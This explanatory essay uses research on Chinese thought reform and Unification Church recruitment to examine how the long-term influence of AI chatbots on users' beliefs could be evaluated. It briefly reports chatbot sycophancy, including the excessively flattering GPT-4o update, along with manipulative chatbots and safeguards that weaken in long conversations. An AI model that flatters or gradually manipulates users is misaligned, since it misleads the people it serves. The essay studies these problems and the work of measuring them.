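# How to evaluate AI's long-term influence on beliefs, using the evidence on cults and thought reform

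## What long-term influence is and why cults are compared with it

Long-term influence gradually changes what a person believes or does over many messages or conversations. Parents and newspapers have always had it, and chatbots now have some of it too, because many people return to the same one every day for months for advice or company. Researchers who test whether artificial intelligence (AI) can change minds have mostly studied single conversations in a laboratory or an online survey. Some have begun to ask whether older research on coercive groups, from Communist prisons in 1950s China to the religious movements that the public calls cults, could help them evaluate long-term influence.

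### What one conversation cannot show

An evaluation is a systematic assessment, before or after a model's release, of what the model can do and what effects it may have. This is roughly the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science guided by more than a hundred experts. Many evaluations resemble an exam. For example, a company gives the model two hundred programming problems and counts the ones it solves.

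Influence fits that format badly. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes it as an AI system convincing a person to do, believe or feel something that they otherwise would not have. Much of the difficulty is in estimating what the person would have come to think without the chatbot, since people change their minds over a few months for all sorts of reasons.

Gausen, who works at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ranks evaluation methods roughly by cost. The cheapest is to check whether a model refuses a request to influence a user in an unacceptable way. The next is to have a simulated user, played by a second language model, hold a longer conversation with it. Experts can also try to provoke bad behaviour by hand, or researchers can read logs of real use. The most expensive method is a randomised trial, which randomly assigns people to different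 chatbots and measures the effects on them. The two cheapest methods are the most common, and both mainly test the model, although influence also depends on who the user is, where they encounter the chatbot and how long they talk to it.

The gap is widest in length. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* tabulates seven persuasion experiments as a representative sample. In two of them, people read a fixed text. In the others, they exchanged a few messages or worked with a chatbot for a set time, and no session in the table has a stated length of more than half an hour. One team followed up with its participants two months later. Such a follow-up is useful, but it can show only how long the effect of one conversation lasts, not what sixty conversations do. Many studies lack even that. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of belief change in dialogues with manipulative chatbots, recorded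 beliefs immediately afterwards and did not check whether any shift lasted.

Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argues that mental-health tests of AI are too short. Multi-turn tests tend to use five turns, whereas harmful exchanges often run to hundreds over days or weeks. Examiners judge a trainee doctor on a whole interview with an actor playing the patient, rather than on one line of speech. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has also acknowledged that its safeguards become less reliable as a conversation lengthens, which is a technical reason for long tests. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which models how a user and a chatbot build up a false belief between them, likewise criticizes single-turn tests for missing how belief escalates over time.

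In one of the longer studies, Gausen's colleagues followed 3,500 people through a month of conversations with chatbots that varied in how much they sought the user's friendship. But such trials are expensive, and a month is still short compared with how long some users have been talking to chatbots regularly.

### What a chatbot carries from one conversation to the next

A language model does not change while someone talks to it. Its internal settings stay as training left them and do not store what a user says. A chatbot appears to know its user because of the text the model receives. Before each reply, the software assembles a context, which is everything the model has in front of it: the company's instructions, the conversation so far and the new message. *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI* (Dobson, 2026) explains that the software also selects summaries of earlier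 chats and places them beside the new prompt, so the chatbot appears to have a continuous memory although the underlying model has not changed. This personalises the replies, so two people who type the same question get different answers.

ChatGPT's memory has grown quickly. According to OpenAI's June 2026 product announcement, *Dreaming*, the first version, in April 2024, relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. A year later, the company added a background process that draws on old chats without being asked. The 2026 version builds on that process and updates its notes over time, so that a planned trip becomes a past one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and the reply names the camera, housing and lights the user owns.

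Besides past chats, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists saved notes, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources ChatGPT can use. Users can read and correct a summary of the information it has about them, but the summary may leave things out, and the sources shown under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. A transcript may lack the notes that shaped the chatbot's replies, so an evaluator who replays the user's messages from a fresh account could get a rather different conversation.

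Companies also differ in what they keep. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that on personal plans the company's chatbot, Claude, saves topics by default while the user is still typing. Health, politics and religious beliefs stay out of memory unless the user opts in. A slow change of mind on these subjects would matter a good deal, so the default could weaken one route to it, though users on paid plans can separately ask Claude to search their old chats. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes context that people build up "across months of conversations". Users can even keep such context when they switch to another company's product. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* invites them to import their stored preferences, or their whole chat history, from a rival product.

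Long-horizon influence doesn't strictly require any of these features, because the person has a memory too. Someone who talks to a chatbot with all of them switched off still carries the beliefs they formed into the next day. Stored memory also lets the chatbot pick up the subject where they left off, without the user having to explain it again.

### The basic terms

Suppose a man suspects that his brother cheated him over their mother's will, and he begins to talk it through with a chatbot in the evenings. Each message from him or the chatbot is a turn, so one question and its answer make two turns. Some studies count differently. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models tailor persuasion to a particular person, counts one message from each side as a single turn, so its six-turn dialogues contain twelve messages.

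A man talks with an AI from March to June. At first he thinks his brother was careless with some paperwork. By June he is sure it was theft and has stopped answering his brother's calls, but he cannot point to any one reply that changed his mind. This is long-horizon influence if the conversations caused the change, but not if a solicitor's letter did, and the chat log alone may not be enough to tell which.

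Persuasion is any influence that aims to change a belief or an action, by fair or unfair means. A cousin can try to persuade the man by showing him the solicitor's accounts or by exploiting his grief. Google DeepMind (2026) draws a similar contrast in healthcare, between a model that supplies the facts for a good decision and a model that uses fear to push someone into a harmful decision. Manipulation can be provisionally defined as influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason and decide.

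Coercion is influence by force, by threat or by taking away a person's options. The brother coerces the man if he threatens to throw him out of the family house unless he signs a waiver.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. For example, a chatbot might tell a man that his furious draft letter is measured and fair. Nobody is trying to change his mind, and the reply may only harden an opinion he already had. An evaluation that instructs a model to argue for a position and measures how many people it persuades could miss this kind of influence altogether.

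In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) points out that ChatGPT gained memory across chats in the same month. Some people in online communities with a spiritual view of AI date a turning point in their outlook to that period. Because the two changes came together, it is hard to tell which of them mattered, or whether either did.

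In everyday speech, a cult is a group whose devotion to a leader or doctrine seems excessive to outsiders and whose hold on its members seems harmful. People might use the word for a yoga school whose students hand over their savings and drop their friends. Because calling a group a cult condemns it before anyone has examined it, most scholars of religion prefer "new religious movement", a neutral term for most of the groups that the public calls cults. When a student leaves university to live with the Unification Church, her parents may say that she has joined a cult, while a sociologist would write that she has joined a new religious movement. The neutral term leaves open whether the group is harmful.

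### Why consult research on coercive groups

Pollak and colleagues directly compare long relationships with chatbots to several older cases in which one party has great influence over another: gurus and their students, charismatic religion, controlling partners, and the high-control groups that the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton and later writers described. These cases share closeness, unequal power and fewer outside checks on reality, a combination that Pollak and colleagues suggest can produce strange or damaging beliefs in susceptible people. They acknowledge that the cases differ widely in setting and severity. Their argument rests on structural similarity, which is a reason to investigate but does not establish that a chatbot affects people as a cult might.

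The comparison between cults and AI has limits. The philosopher Lucy Osler, interviewed in Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026), says that she carries Claude around with her, but not a cult "tailored to agree with me". She adds that other people, even those who encourage a delusion, have their own connection to the world, while a chatbot keeps its user at the centre of the conversation.

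Evaluators already borrow from this research, though not always carefully. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025), a test of persuasion safety, includes "Exploitative Cult Tactics" in its list of unethical strategies. The category covers overwhelming affection followed by isolation, control of information, loss of sleep and emotional manipulation. An evaluator cannot tell from such a broad label which of these happened, and isolation is also listed separately. The definition also assumes that such tactics "control and indoctrinate members", which is close to what scholars of these groups have disputed for decades.

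Since the 1950s, when Lifton and the psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed people who had come out of Chinese Communist captivity, psychiatrists and sociologists have studied how beliefs change over weeks and years under pressure from others. Few other bodies of research cover such long periods. Much of this research's usefulness comes from a bitter dispute over brainwashing, the contested claim that techniques of influence can override a person's will and install beliefs. The dispute forced researchers to explain how anyone could tell influence from free choice. A convert who says she chose her new life freely may be right, but she might well say the same if she had been deceived. An evaluator faces the same difficulty when a chatbot user reports that months of conversation have finally let him see his family clearly.

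The evidence on cults and thought reform is of several kinds, all with known weaknesses. Interviews with former prisoners give the closest view of the most severe coercion, but they took place afterwards. The interviewers had no measure of what the prisoners believed before their arrest, and they relied on what frightened, exhausted people could recall.

Counts of recruits are a useful check on dramatic stories. A sociologist can record how many people came to an introductory workshop, how many joined and how many remained two years later. But these figures show little about what people were thinking, and the recruitment rate depends heavily on whether the count starts with everyone who came to a first dinner or only those who stayed for the weekend.

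Former members know a group from the inside in a way that visitors cannot. But they describe it after leaving, and a person who left in anger, or whose relatives persuaded her to leave, may now see things she once welcomed as manipulation, perhaps rightly. Asking current members instead does not help much, because their loyalties bias their accounts in the other direction.

Court records contain sworn testimony, cross-examination, and sometimes internal documents that a group would never have published. But the lawyers chose the witnesses to win a case. When a judge excludes an expert on brainwashing, the ruling decides what the court may hear and doesn't settle whether the expert's theory is true.

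Chatbot conversations leave a written record of what each side said, which researchers of coercive groups rarely had. The record still does not reliably show what a user was thinking because, as Morrin warns, two users can write much the same words in very different states of mind. Anyone who evaluates long-term influence therefore has two questions to answer. The first is which patterns in a chatbot's conduct across many turns are manipulative, including patterns in which no single message looks wrong. The second is how to measure a belief that changes gradually and tell whether the conversations changed it. Evidence on one question cannot stand in for evidence on the other, because a chatbot might flatter and frighten a user who takes no notice, and another might change someone's mind over a year using only sound arguments.

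## Thought reform of prisoners in China and Korea

The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950, in a newspaper article about Communist China. He was translating *hsi nao* ("wash brain"), which he had heard from Chinese informants. The Communist Party's name for its programme is usually translated as thought reform or ideological remoulding. The programme combined confession of past wrongs with re-education in Communist beliefs, and the Party ran it in universities, offices and peasant associations as well as in prisons.

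Hunter's word "brainwashing" caught on because of the Korean War. Some American prisoners made propaganda broadcasts for their captors, and several airmen confessed to waging germ warfare. Brainwashing seemed to explain both, and it let American officials dismiss the confessions without blaming the men.

Soon people were using the word "brainwashing" for almost any influence they disliked. Lifton (1961), in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, recalls a woman who came back from Moscow saying that the Russians were brainwashing expectant mothers to prepare them for natural childbirth. Southern segregationists said that "left-wing brainwashing" had influenced the Supreme Court. Lifton rejected the popular picture of brainwashing as an irresistible, almost magical technique, but he also thought it was a myth that the word described nothing real.

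### What happened to the prisoners

Five men with revolvers arrested a French doctor, whom Lifton calls Charles Vincent, on a Shanghai street. He had practised in China for twenty years. They put him in a cell of about eight feet by twelve with eight Chinese prisoners, who hoped to earn an earlier release by reforming him. His cellmates sat him in the middle, called him a spy and told him to confess. These sessions, known as "struggles", took up his days, and he was interrogated at night. The first interrogation lasted ten hours. When Vincent still said he was innocent, the judge had his hands cuffed behind his back and his ankles chained. He had to eat from his bowl like a dog, and his cellmates told him he had only himself to blame.

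On the second night he invented a spy ring, hoping for better treatment, but the judge rejected the story as inconsistent. He then tried to recount every conversation he had ever had in China. He went eight days and nights without sleep, and by the end he would agree to whatever number of intelligence reports the judge suggested.

After three weeks, officials told him to list everyone he knew, and over the next two weeks his descriptions turned into denunciations. He then had to look at his own past from "the people's standpoint", which meant treating news and intelligence as the same thing. Mentioning to an American journalist that he had seen the Communist army's horse-drawn artillery now counted as espionage, as did telling an acquaintance the price of shoes.

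About two months after Vincent's arrest, his chains came off. The judge let him sit down, spoke kindly and promised to release him soon if he confessed completely and worked at his reform. Each of the three times he denied something, he was chained again for two or three days. He then joined the cell's study group, which took up ten to sixteen hours a day. One prisoner read aloud from a Communist text, and each of the others had to give an opinion and criticise everyone else's. This continued for most of his three and a half years in prison. Officials twice had him revise his confession, and it became shorter and closer to real events each time. Eventually he helped to reform other prisoners and taught medical classes. He signed the final confession in front of film cameras, received a sentence he had already served, and left on a ship for Hong Kong.

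Lifton found the same general sequence in the accounts of all twenty-five Westerners he interviewed, though some had been treated less brutally. Vincent was hardly ever alone, but he was isolated because nobody around him would agree that he was a doctor and not a spy. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) contrasts this with Soviet practice, in which interrogators usually kept a prisoner alone. The Chinese surrounded a prisoner with cellmates who were further along in their own reform, and these cellmates did most of the work of reforming him.

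Soldiers captured in Korea underwent milder indoctrination, though many first had to survive hunger, cold and forced marches. In the permanent camps, the Chinese held compulsory lectures and discussion groups, separated officers from their men and rewarded informers. Schein, then an Army psychologist, interviewed returning prisoners in 1953. He concluded that the indoctrination had not been very effective but the social control had been. The Chinese had undermined the ties among prisoners so thoroughly that many collaborated, most without changing their political beliefs.

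### How Lifton studied thought reform

Lifton had also met returning prisoners of war while serving as an Air Force psychiatrist. He arrived in Hong Kong in January 1954, planning a brief stopover, and stayed seventeen months to interview people who had come out of China itself. His twenty-five Western subjects included seven Germans, seven French, five Americans, and one each from the Dutch, Belgian, Canadian, Italian, Irish and White Russian communities, though summaries of his book sometimes describe them all as American. Thirteen of the twenty-five were missionaries. He also interviewed fifteen Chinese, mostly through interpreters.

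Lifton typically saw a Western subject for eight or nine two-hour sessions over less than three weeks. Many had crossed the border only days before. He followed up many of them in Europe and America three or four years later and found that their stories had changed, which makes the early interviews especially valuable. Some people were guarded even in the early interviews. Vincent asked which side Lifton was on before he would talk, and wondered whether someone else was supplying the questions. Two of the people who seemed most thoroughly converted refused to discuss their experiences with him.

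The Chinese interviews have a different weakness. Lifton's subjects were refugees who had chosen to leave, and he considered all of them failures of thought reform. Some also hoped he could help them find work or get to the United States. In early sessions they tended to use the anti-Communist phrases they thought he wanted to hear, and they revealed their mixed feelings only after weeks or months.

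### Eight criteria of totalism

Lifton used these interviews to identify eight features of what he called ideological totalism, the combination of an extreme ideology and people's own tendency toward all-or-nothing thinking.

| Criterion | What it means | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | Those in charge control what people see, hear, read and say, and try to control what they think. | Vincent's cellmates wrote down his words, movements and expressions for the prison authorities. |
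| Mystical manipulation | Those in charge provoke feelings and behaviour that seem to arise spontaneously, and justify this by a higher purpose. | Vincent thought that confessing real events in exaggerated form was his own clever idea, and realised only later that officials had steered him to it. |
| Demand for purity | The group divides everything into pure and impure and demands a perfection that nobody can reach. | When Vincent took up too much room in his sleep, his cellmates called it "imperialistic expansion". |
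| Cult of confession | People must keep exposing their faults and private thoughts, whether or not they have anything to confess. | If Vincent produced no "wrong thoughts" for a week, his cellmates accused him of resisting. |
| Sacred science | The group treats its doctrine as both morally beyond question and scientifically exact. | When Vincent wondered why China had not confiscated all capitalist property, his cellmates treated the question as a fault in him and supplied facts until he gave in. |
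| Loading the language | Stock phrases reduce complicated questions to a verdict and so bring thought to an end. | A Chinese student, Mr Hu, said that after using the same words for so long, "you feel chained". |
| Doctrine over person | When someone's experience conflicts with the doctrine, the doctrine wins. | An Italian priest, Father Luca, came to believe parts of his own false confession. |
| Dispensing of existence | The group decides who has a right to exist and who does not. | Communist doctrine excluded "reactionaries" from "the people", so some European prisoners adopted a second pronunciation of the word to keep its ordinary meaning. |

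Lifton offered the list as a way to judge any environment, and later checklists of manipulative patterns are partly based on it. The more clearly a setting shows all eight features, the more it resembles thought reform. But he warned against easy comparisons, because no setting is completely totalist and many fairly moderate ones show some of the signs. The list also has no scoring rule, so two observers could agree about what happens in a strict monastery and still disagree about whether it shows the "demand for purity," one of the eight features.

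The examples clarify Lifton's criteria but cannot test them, because he derived the criteria from the same interviews. A test would need groups he had not studied and an independent measure of what those groups did to people. By the 1980s, people who tried to talk recruits out of cults were using the chapter. Lifton heard that cult leaders were studying it too, apparently to show that their own groups were different.

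### Schein's three stages

Schein and two colleagues wanted to explain how the beliefs of some American civilians had changed in Chinese prisons. They interviewed fifteen people who had either yielded to thought reform or resisted it, several years after most of them had come home. They also used published memoirs and government documents. They preferred the term "coercive persuasion" to "brainwashing", because the prisoners were "coerced into allowing themselves to be persuaded". They thought that a real clash of beliefs took place in the cells and that the prisoners were neither broken nor psychotic. They found no evidence for the then-common theory that the Chinese or the Soviets had systematically used Pavlov's work on conditioning. Lifton later testified about coercive persuasion at Patty Hearst's 1976 trial for bank robbery.

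Schein described the process in three stages, whose names he took from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. The first, unfreezing, loosens a person's existing beliefs and sense of who he is. Exhaustion, guilt and the loss of anyone who would confirm them all contribute to it. Vincent knew that he was a doctor, but for weeks everyone he met told him that medicine was only his cover.

Changing begins when the prisoner looks for a new way to understand his situation. He usually takes it from the people around him, particularly those he has come to identify with. Vincent's cellmates taught him a new definition of spying under which the conversation about artillery made him guilty, so they did not need to plant a false memory of it.

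In refreezing, the new belief comes to fit the rest of the person's outlook, and other people confirm it. Near the end of his sentence, Vincent had privileges, pupils and the approval of his captors, all of which supported his new view of himself.

This last stage also explains why a change can be reversed. A released prisoner loses the people who kept confirming the new belief and returns to people who reject it. Within days of reaching Hong Kong, Vincent saw a modern French steamer in the harbour and began to doubt the claim he had learned in prison that France was an American colony. The model fits his case well, but Schein and his colleagues built it after the fact to explain very few cases. They asked readers to treat even their firmer statements as hypotheses.

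### Compliance, temporary belief and lasting conversion

Popular accounts of brainwashing tend to treat three different outcomes as one. A prisoner may comply without believing what his captors teach, he may believe it during captivity and for some time afterwards, or he may still believe it after years of living among people who do not.

Compliance was very common. Almost all the American civilians Schein and colleagues considered had reportedly made politically damaging confessions, but only a small percentage appeared to be converts when they came home. Vincent was only complying when he invented a spy ring. He said every prisoner tried to cheat the government in this way.

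His later state of mind is harder to classify. He called it "a special kind of belief", which he accepted without being absolutely convinced, because disagreement always brought trouble. Over dinner in Hong Kong, he told a Chinese merchant whom he took for a Communist sympathiser that he felt guilty of his crimes. The next morning he wrote to his wife and denied them all. Someone who had only heard the dinner conversation or only read the letter would have misjudged what he believed.

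Lifton sorted his twenty-five Westerners by what they said and seemed to feel soon after their release. Fifteen were openly confused about what they believed, eight denounced thought reform and seemed to have resisted it, and two seemed to be converts. These groups were not sharply distinct. One resister, a Belgian bishop, had at first wondered whether there was imperialism in him. He recovered by silently translating the lessons into religious terms, replacing the state with God.

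Jane Darrow, a Canadian teacher born in China to missionary parents, was one of the two apparent converts. After more than four years in prison, she told reporters that her arrest had been justified. But she had never managed to believe that she was a spy, even when she admired what the Communists were doing for China. Three months after her release, she had begun to have doubts and expected to become a left-wing liberal again.

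After three or four years, most of Lifton's Western subjects were more hostile to Communism than they had been before their arrest. He counted one lasting convert among the twenty-five, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, and had heard of perhaps one or two more among scores of other former prisoners. Lifton interviewed whoever he could reach, so one in twenty-five is not a reliable estimate of the conversion rate. Still, his numbers give little support to the idea that the Chinese had found a dependable way to produce lasting converts.

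He also thought that nobody who went through prison thought reform ever completely got rid of its picture of the world. This claim depends on his psychoanalytic reading of the interviews, and is harder to check than what people told him they believed. His subjects also consistently said that the experience had left them emotionally stronger and more sensitive to other people.

In Korea, twenty-one American prisoners refused to go home, while about 4,400 returned. The refusals became the most famous evidence for brainwashing, but they do not show what the men believed. A man who had informed on other prisoners had reason to fear a court martial or revenge, whatever he thought of Communism. Most of the twenty-one left China over the next dozen years or so, but that does not show what they believed either, since a man may keep his politics and still be homesick.

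The Hundred Flowers campaign of 1956 and 1957, in which the Party invited criticism, provides some evidence about Chinese intellectuals other than the refugees. Lifton judged that the response surprised the Communists as much as anyone. Many of the critics had been through years of thought reform. They recanted in public when the Party turned on them, and Lifton suspected that some of the repentance was real.

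### What captives can show about people who are free to leave

Every Westerner in these studies was a prisoner, and every prisoner faced both the discussion groups and the threats. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the change was due to argument and how much to chains, lack of sleep and the fear of execution.

The experience of Lifton's Chinese subjects was somewhat closer to influence without confinement. Most had undergone reform at ordinary universities or at "revolutionary universities", closed institutions whose courses usually lasted six months. Some students went under barely disguised pressure, but others applied because they wanted to adapt to the new government or thought a diploma would help them. They were not in cells, but the state could ruin their careers or imprison them for holding the wrong views.

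Lasting conversion was rare, which counts against strong claims about mind control. If years of near-total control over prisoners' surroundings seldom produced beliefs that outlasted it, we should be sceptical that conversation alone can reliably override anybody's will. But milder influence does not necessarily have weaker effects. The prisoners' new beliefs faded after the pressure stopped, when they were among people who disputed them. Someone who willingly returns to the same source of influence every evening may never have such a break. Many prisoners also had good reason to hate the people who had tried to change them, and Lifton thought that beliefs imposed by force were especially likely to provoke a reaction. A person who enjoyed being influenced has less reason to react that way.

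Schein and colleagues believed their model could apply to influence in ordinary life, but they thought it could only be properly tested in comparable situations at home, where researchers could repeat their observations. The religious movements of the 1970s came closer to providing such a test, because most of their recruits could leave.

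## How many people joined and left new religious movements

The Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Korea in 1954, recruited young adults in many Western cities during the 1970s. Outsiders called its followers Moonies. Full-time members lived together, sold flowers on the street and looked for new recruits. They believed that Moon was the Messiah and were willing to marry people they had never met. Parents and newspapers often attributed this to brainwashing. But the church did not imprison its recruits, so sociologists could count how many people accepted its invitations and how many stayed.

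### From a first conversation to membership

A friendly stranger near a San Francisco bus station might invite a young man with a rucksack to dinner at a shared house. After the meal and a short talk, his hosts would suggest a weekend workshop in the country, which mixed lectures on Moon's teachings with discussion groups, games and singing. Guests who wanted to hear more could stay for a week, and then for a course of about three weeks. By the end, they had spent about a month among members, and some were ready to move in.

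Recruiters often did not say which group they belonged to. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter, who talked to members across the United States, estimated that deception had brought in about half of the new recruits in the early 1970s. The British sociologist Eileen Barker asked American members when they had learned that the group was Moon's church, and 18 per cent said only after they had joined, according to *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of her book *The Making of a Moonie*. Both figures could be right, since a guest might come to dinner without knowing who the hosts were but find out before joining.

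At the workshops, members showered guests with affection, rarely left them alone and held back important information about the church. In San Francisco they gave Barker a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". The anthropologist Galanti (1984) attended a three-day workshop in Northern California under an assumed identity. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, she reports that she did not find the brainwashing techniques she had expected, but was struck by how subtly and powerfully the members influenced her.

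Leaving could take persistence. One guest at Barrytown, in New York State, insisted on going home after a seven-day workshop. Members promised to call a taxi but never did, and when the guest called one, the guest's backpack went missing. Even so, the guest was able to phone for a taxi, which the prisoners Lifton studied could not do.

### Barker's study

Barker's research began when a member of the church visited her at the London School of Economics, worried that a sociologist was about to give a paper on the church based only on press reports and one disaffected former member. Barker replied that the church gave scholars little choice, and he asked whether she would study it if she had access. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that it took about two years to agree terms. She wanted independent funding, which came from a British public research council. She also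 wanted a complete list of British members so she could draw a random sample. The church feared that the list might reach "deprogrammers", who kidnapped members to make them give up their faith. It eventually supplied every member's dates of birth and joining, but not their full names.

Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. She also gave questionnaires to members, people who had attended workshops, and a control group from similar backgrounds with no connection to the church. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists her British samples as 224 members, 217 workshop attenders and 1,621 people who had applied to attend.

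She used the comparison groups to check whether members were unusual. Members were mostly middle-class and in their twenties, about two-thirds were men, and they were no less educated than the controls. She found no clear sign that they were suggestible. They had often had happy childhoods, followed by a dip in happiness and self-confidence that came later than it does for most people. Members differed most from everyone else when asked about their ideals at the time they met the church. They tended to say that they had wanted "something" but did not know what. British members were more like the British controls than like American members.

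These answers depend on memory, and members were describing their old lives after adopting a religion that gave those lives a new meaning. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, a review of research on new religions, notes that most people's accounts of their conversions become more selective over time. She avoided this problem in her count of workshop guests by following more than a thousand people who attended a residential workshop in the London area in 1979 and recording what they did next. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years.

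Later writers give different figures for the same study. *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*, the essayist Gwern's collection of excerpts, quotes two sets. In a 1989 handbook, Barker writes that 90 per cent of guests had no further involvement, 8 per cent joined for more than a week, and less than 4 per cent were still members two years later. The economist Laurence Iannaccone writes that "fewer than 25%" joined for more than a week and 5 per cent were full-time members after a year. Sexton gives 10 per cent for more than a week and 4 per cent after two years.

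Most of the differences between these figures can be explained. The 5 per cent and the 4 per cent refer to different dates. Sexton's 10 per cent probably combines everyone who joined with the slightly smaller number who lasted more than a week. "Fewer than 25%" is technically correct if the figure was 8 per cent, but it is misleading as an estimate. Barker repeatedly reported that 90 per cent of the guests did not join, which she could not have done if nearly a quarter had joined. Iannaccone may have been counting a looser kind of involvement.

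For 1,000 guests, the figures work out roughly as follows.

| Stage | People remaining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a residential workshop in 1979 | 1,000 | Starting group |
| Joined the church | About 100 | Barker |
| Stayed for more than a week | About 80 | Barker's 1989 handbook |
| Full-time members after one year | About 50 | Iannaccone's account of Barker |
| Full-time members after two years | Just under 40 | Barker's 1989 handbook |

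About half of those who joined left within a year, but only about a fifth of the remaining 50 left in the next year. The figures come from different accounts, so the exact fractions are unreliable. It is still plausible that people left at a slower rate after the first year, because those who liked the life least would tend to leave first.

The share of people the church kept depends heavily on where the count starts. Iannaccone also reports that fewer than 1 in 200 of all the people who visited one of the church's centres were members two years later. If those members were the 40 people at the bottom of the table, more than 8,000 people must have visited. Barker's own figure for visitors is lower still, with at most 1 in 1,000 in the church by the mid-1980s. Two writers who agree on the number of members can therefore report different results, one that the church kept 4 per cent of the people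 it tried to recruit and the other that it kept almost nobody.

Researchers studying chatbots' long-term influence need to be equally clear about which users they start counting from. A company could start with everyone who opened an account, came back the next day or talked to the chatbot for a month. If it surveyed only people who had used the chatbot daily for two years, it would miss everyone who stopped or used it less often, just as a study of a religious movement would miss those who left if it interviewed only the 40 who stayed.

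### What low retention shows

Barker concluded that the church's techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible", and her data support this. Most people who agreed to spend a weekend with the church did not join. Galanter found similar results in America, so the pattern was not specific to London. More recently, Barker has found that most of the first members to be born into the church have also left.

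Other movements also lost people quickly. The Children of God, later called The Family, took in more than 57,000 people in its first twenty-five years or so, but had about 3,000 adult members at the end of that period. High turnover helps explain why these groups seemed bigger than they were. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, indignant listeners rang in, including one who said he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right if most of those hundreds had since left.

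Some retention figures are much less reliable than Barker's. *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'* includes an estimate that the Church of Scientology kept just under 2 per cent of its recruits. The estimate came from dividing 150,000 active members by the 8 million people "exposed" to Scientology over fifty years. Nobody had followed those 8 million people, and "exposed" might mean anything from taking courses for years to reading a single book.

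Low retention does not show that the workshops had no effect, because hardly any of the guests would have been selling flowers for Moon two years later if they had never met the church. Critics pointed out that only about 1 per cent of the people at Billy Graham's Christian rallies came forward to commit themselves, and those people then went back to their jobs. The comparison is not quite fair, since workshop guests had already accepted several invitations and most people at a rally had accepted one. Still, keeping 4 per cent of guests as full-time workers is remarkable for a programme that starts with a weekend.

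A method can fail on most people and still change a few of them a great deal. Anthony and Robbins (2004), in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements*, quote a social psychology textbook by Philip Zimbardo and colleagues on this point. When influence works on some people and not others, observers tend to credit the personalities of those affected more than the technique, even where its impact on particular people "may be substantial". The observers may be right, but a success rate cannot show whether they are.

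Two workshops could each start with 1,000 guests and end with 40 members for different reasons. In the first, every guest is equally persuadable and has a 4 per cent chance of being won over. In the second, 960 guests could never be persuaded, while the other 40 arrived looking for a demanding religious life and would have joined almost any group that offered one. Barker's count would be the same for both, so we cannot tell from it whether a workshop changed people's minds or recruited people who were already looking for such a life. Her comparison groups suggest that members were searching for something, which gives some support to the second explanation, but most people who are searching for something do not join the Unification Church.

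The people who stay are also a selected group. Those who are bored, sceptical, busy or missing their partners drop out at each stage, so long-standing members may differ from the original guests even if the lectures changed nobody's mind. Comparing members with people who left would therefore confuse the church's effect with people's reasons for staying. Nobody seems to have run a clean test, which would mean inviting some applicants at random, turning the others away and following both groups for two years.

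A group can also affect a person greatly before they leave. Chris Edwards, a former member, spent seven months in the church, according to The New York Review of Books' retelling of his memoir. He recruited and sold flowers for seventeen hours at a stretch, and nearly lost an infected hand because the group would not let him see a doctor. His account is hostile, but if it is roughly accurate, a two-year count would still record him only as someone who left.

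Joining a movement, like the American prisoners' refusal to go home from Korea, is an action that doesn't show what a person believed. To learn what people believed, researchers had to ask them during recruitment.

### Friendship before belief

*Becoming a World-Saver* (1965) was one of the first attempts to describe conversion as it happened. John Lofland and Rodney Stark had watched a small group of early American followers of Moon's church seek recruits around San Francisco in the early 1960s, when hardly anybody had heard of Moon. They gave the group a false name and proposed seven conditions for a complete conversion. A person feels a lasting tension in his life, tends to understand problems in religious terms, and has started looking for a religion that suits him. He meets the group at a turning point, perhaps after losing a job or finishing college, and becomes close to at least one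 member. His ties to people outside are weak, or he lets them weaken. Finally, he spends so much time with members that he starts working for the group himself. Lofland and Stark thought that someone who met only the first six would profess the beliefs but do little about them.

Unexpectedly, people usually grew fond of a member before they were convinced by the doctrine. They found it easier to take seriously because someone they trusted believed it. For some, converting largely meant coming round to their new friends' opinions.

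Lofland and Stark derived their seven conditions by looking back at a small number of converts, which made the conditions look more necessary than they were. Many people who are tense, religious and between jobs never join a movement. When the sociologist Max Heirich compared Catholics who had joined a charismatic prayer movement with similar Catholics who had not, he found that stress did little to distinguish the two groups. David Snow and Cynthia Phillips (1980) tested the model on American converts to Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist movement. They agreed that close bonds with members and intensive contact mattered. But they doubted that converts had to be unusually tense beforehand, because new believers learn to describe their old lives as troubled. They also found that recruits did not need to lose their outside ties, and that many had joined with friends or relatives.

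Arthur Greil and David Rudy's (1984) review of ten case studies also found that bonds and intensive interaction were the most dependable parts of the model. The other conditions varied with the kind of group. A movement that asks people to leave home and work for it full time may well attract those with few commitments, while one that asks them to chant in the evenings can recruit whole families.

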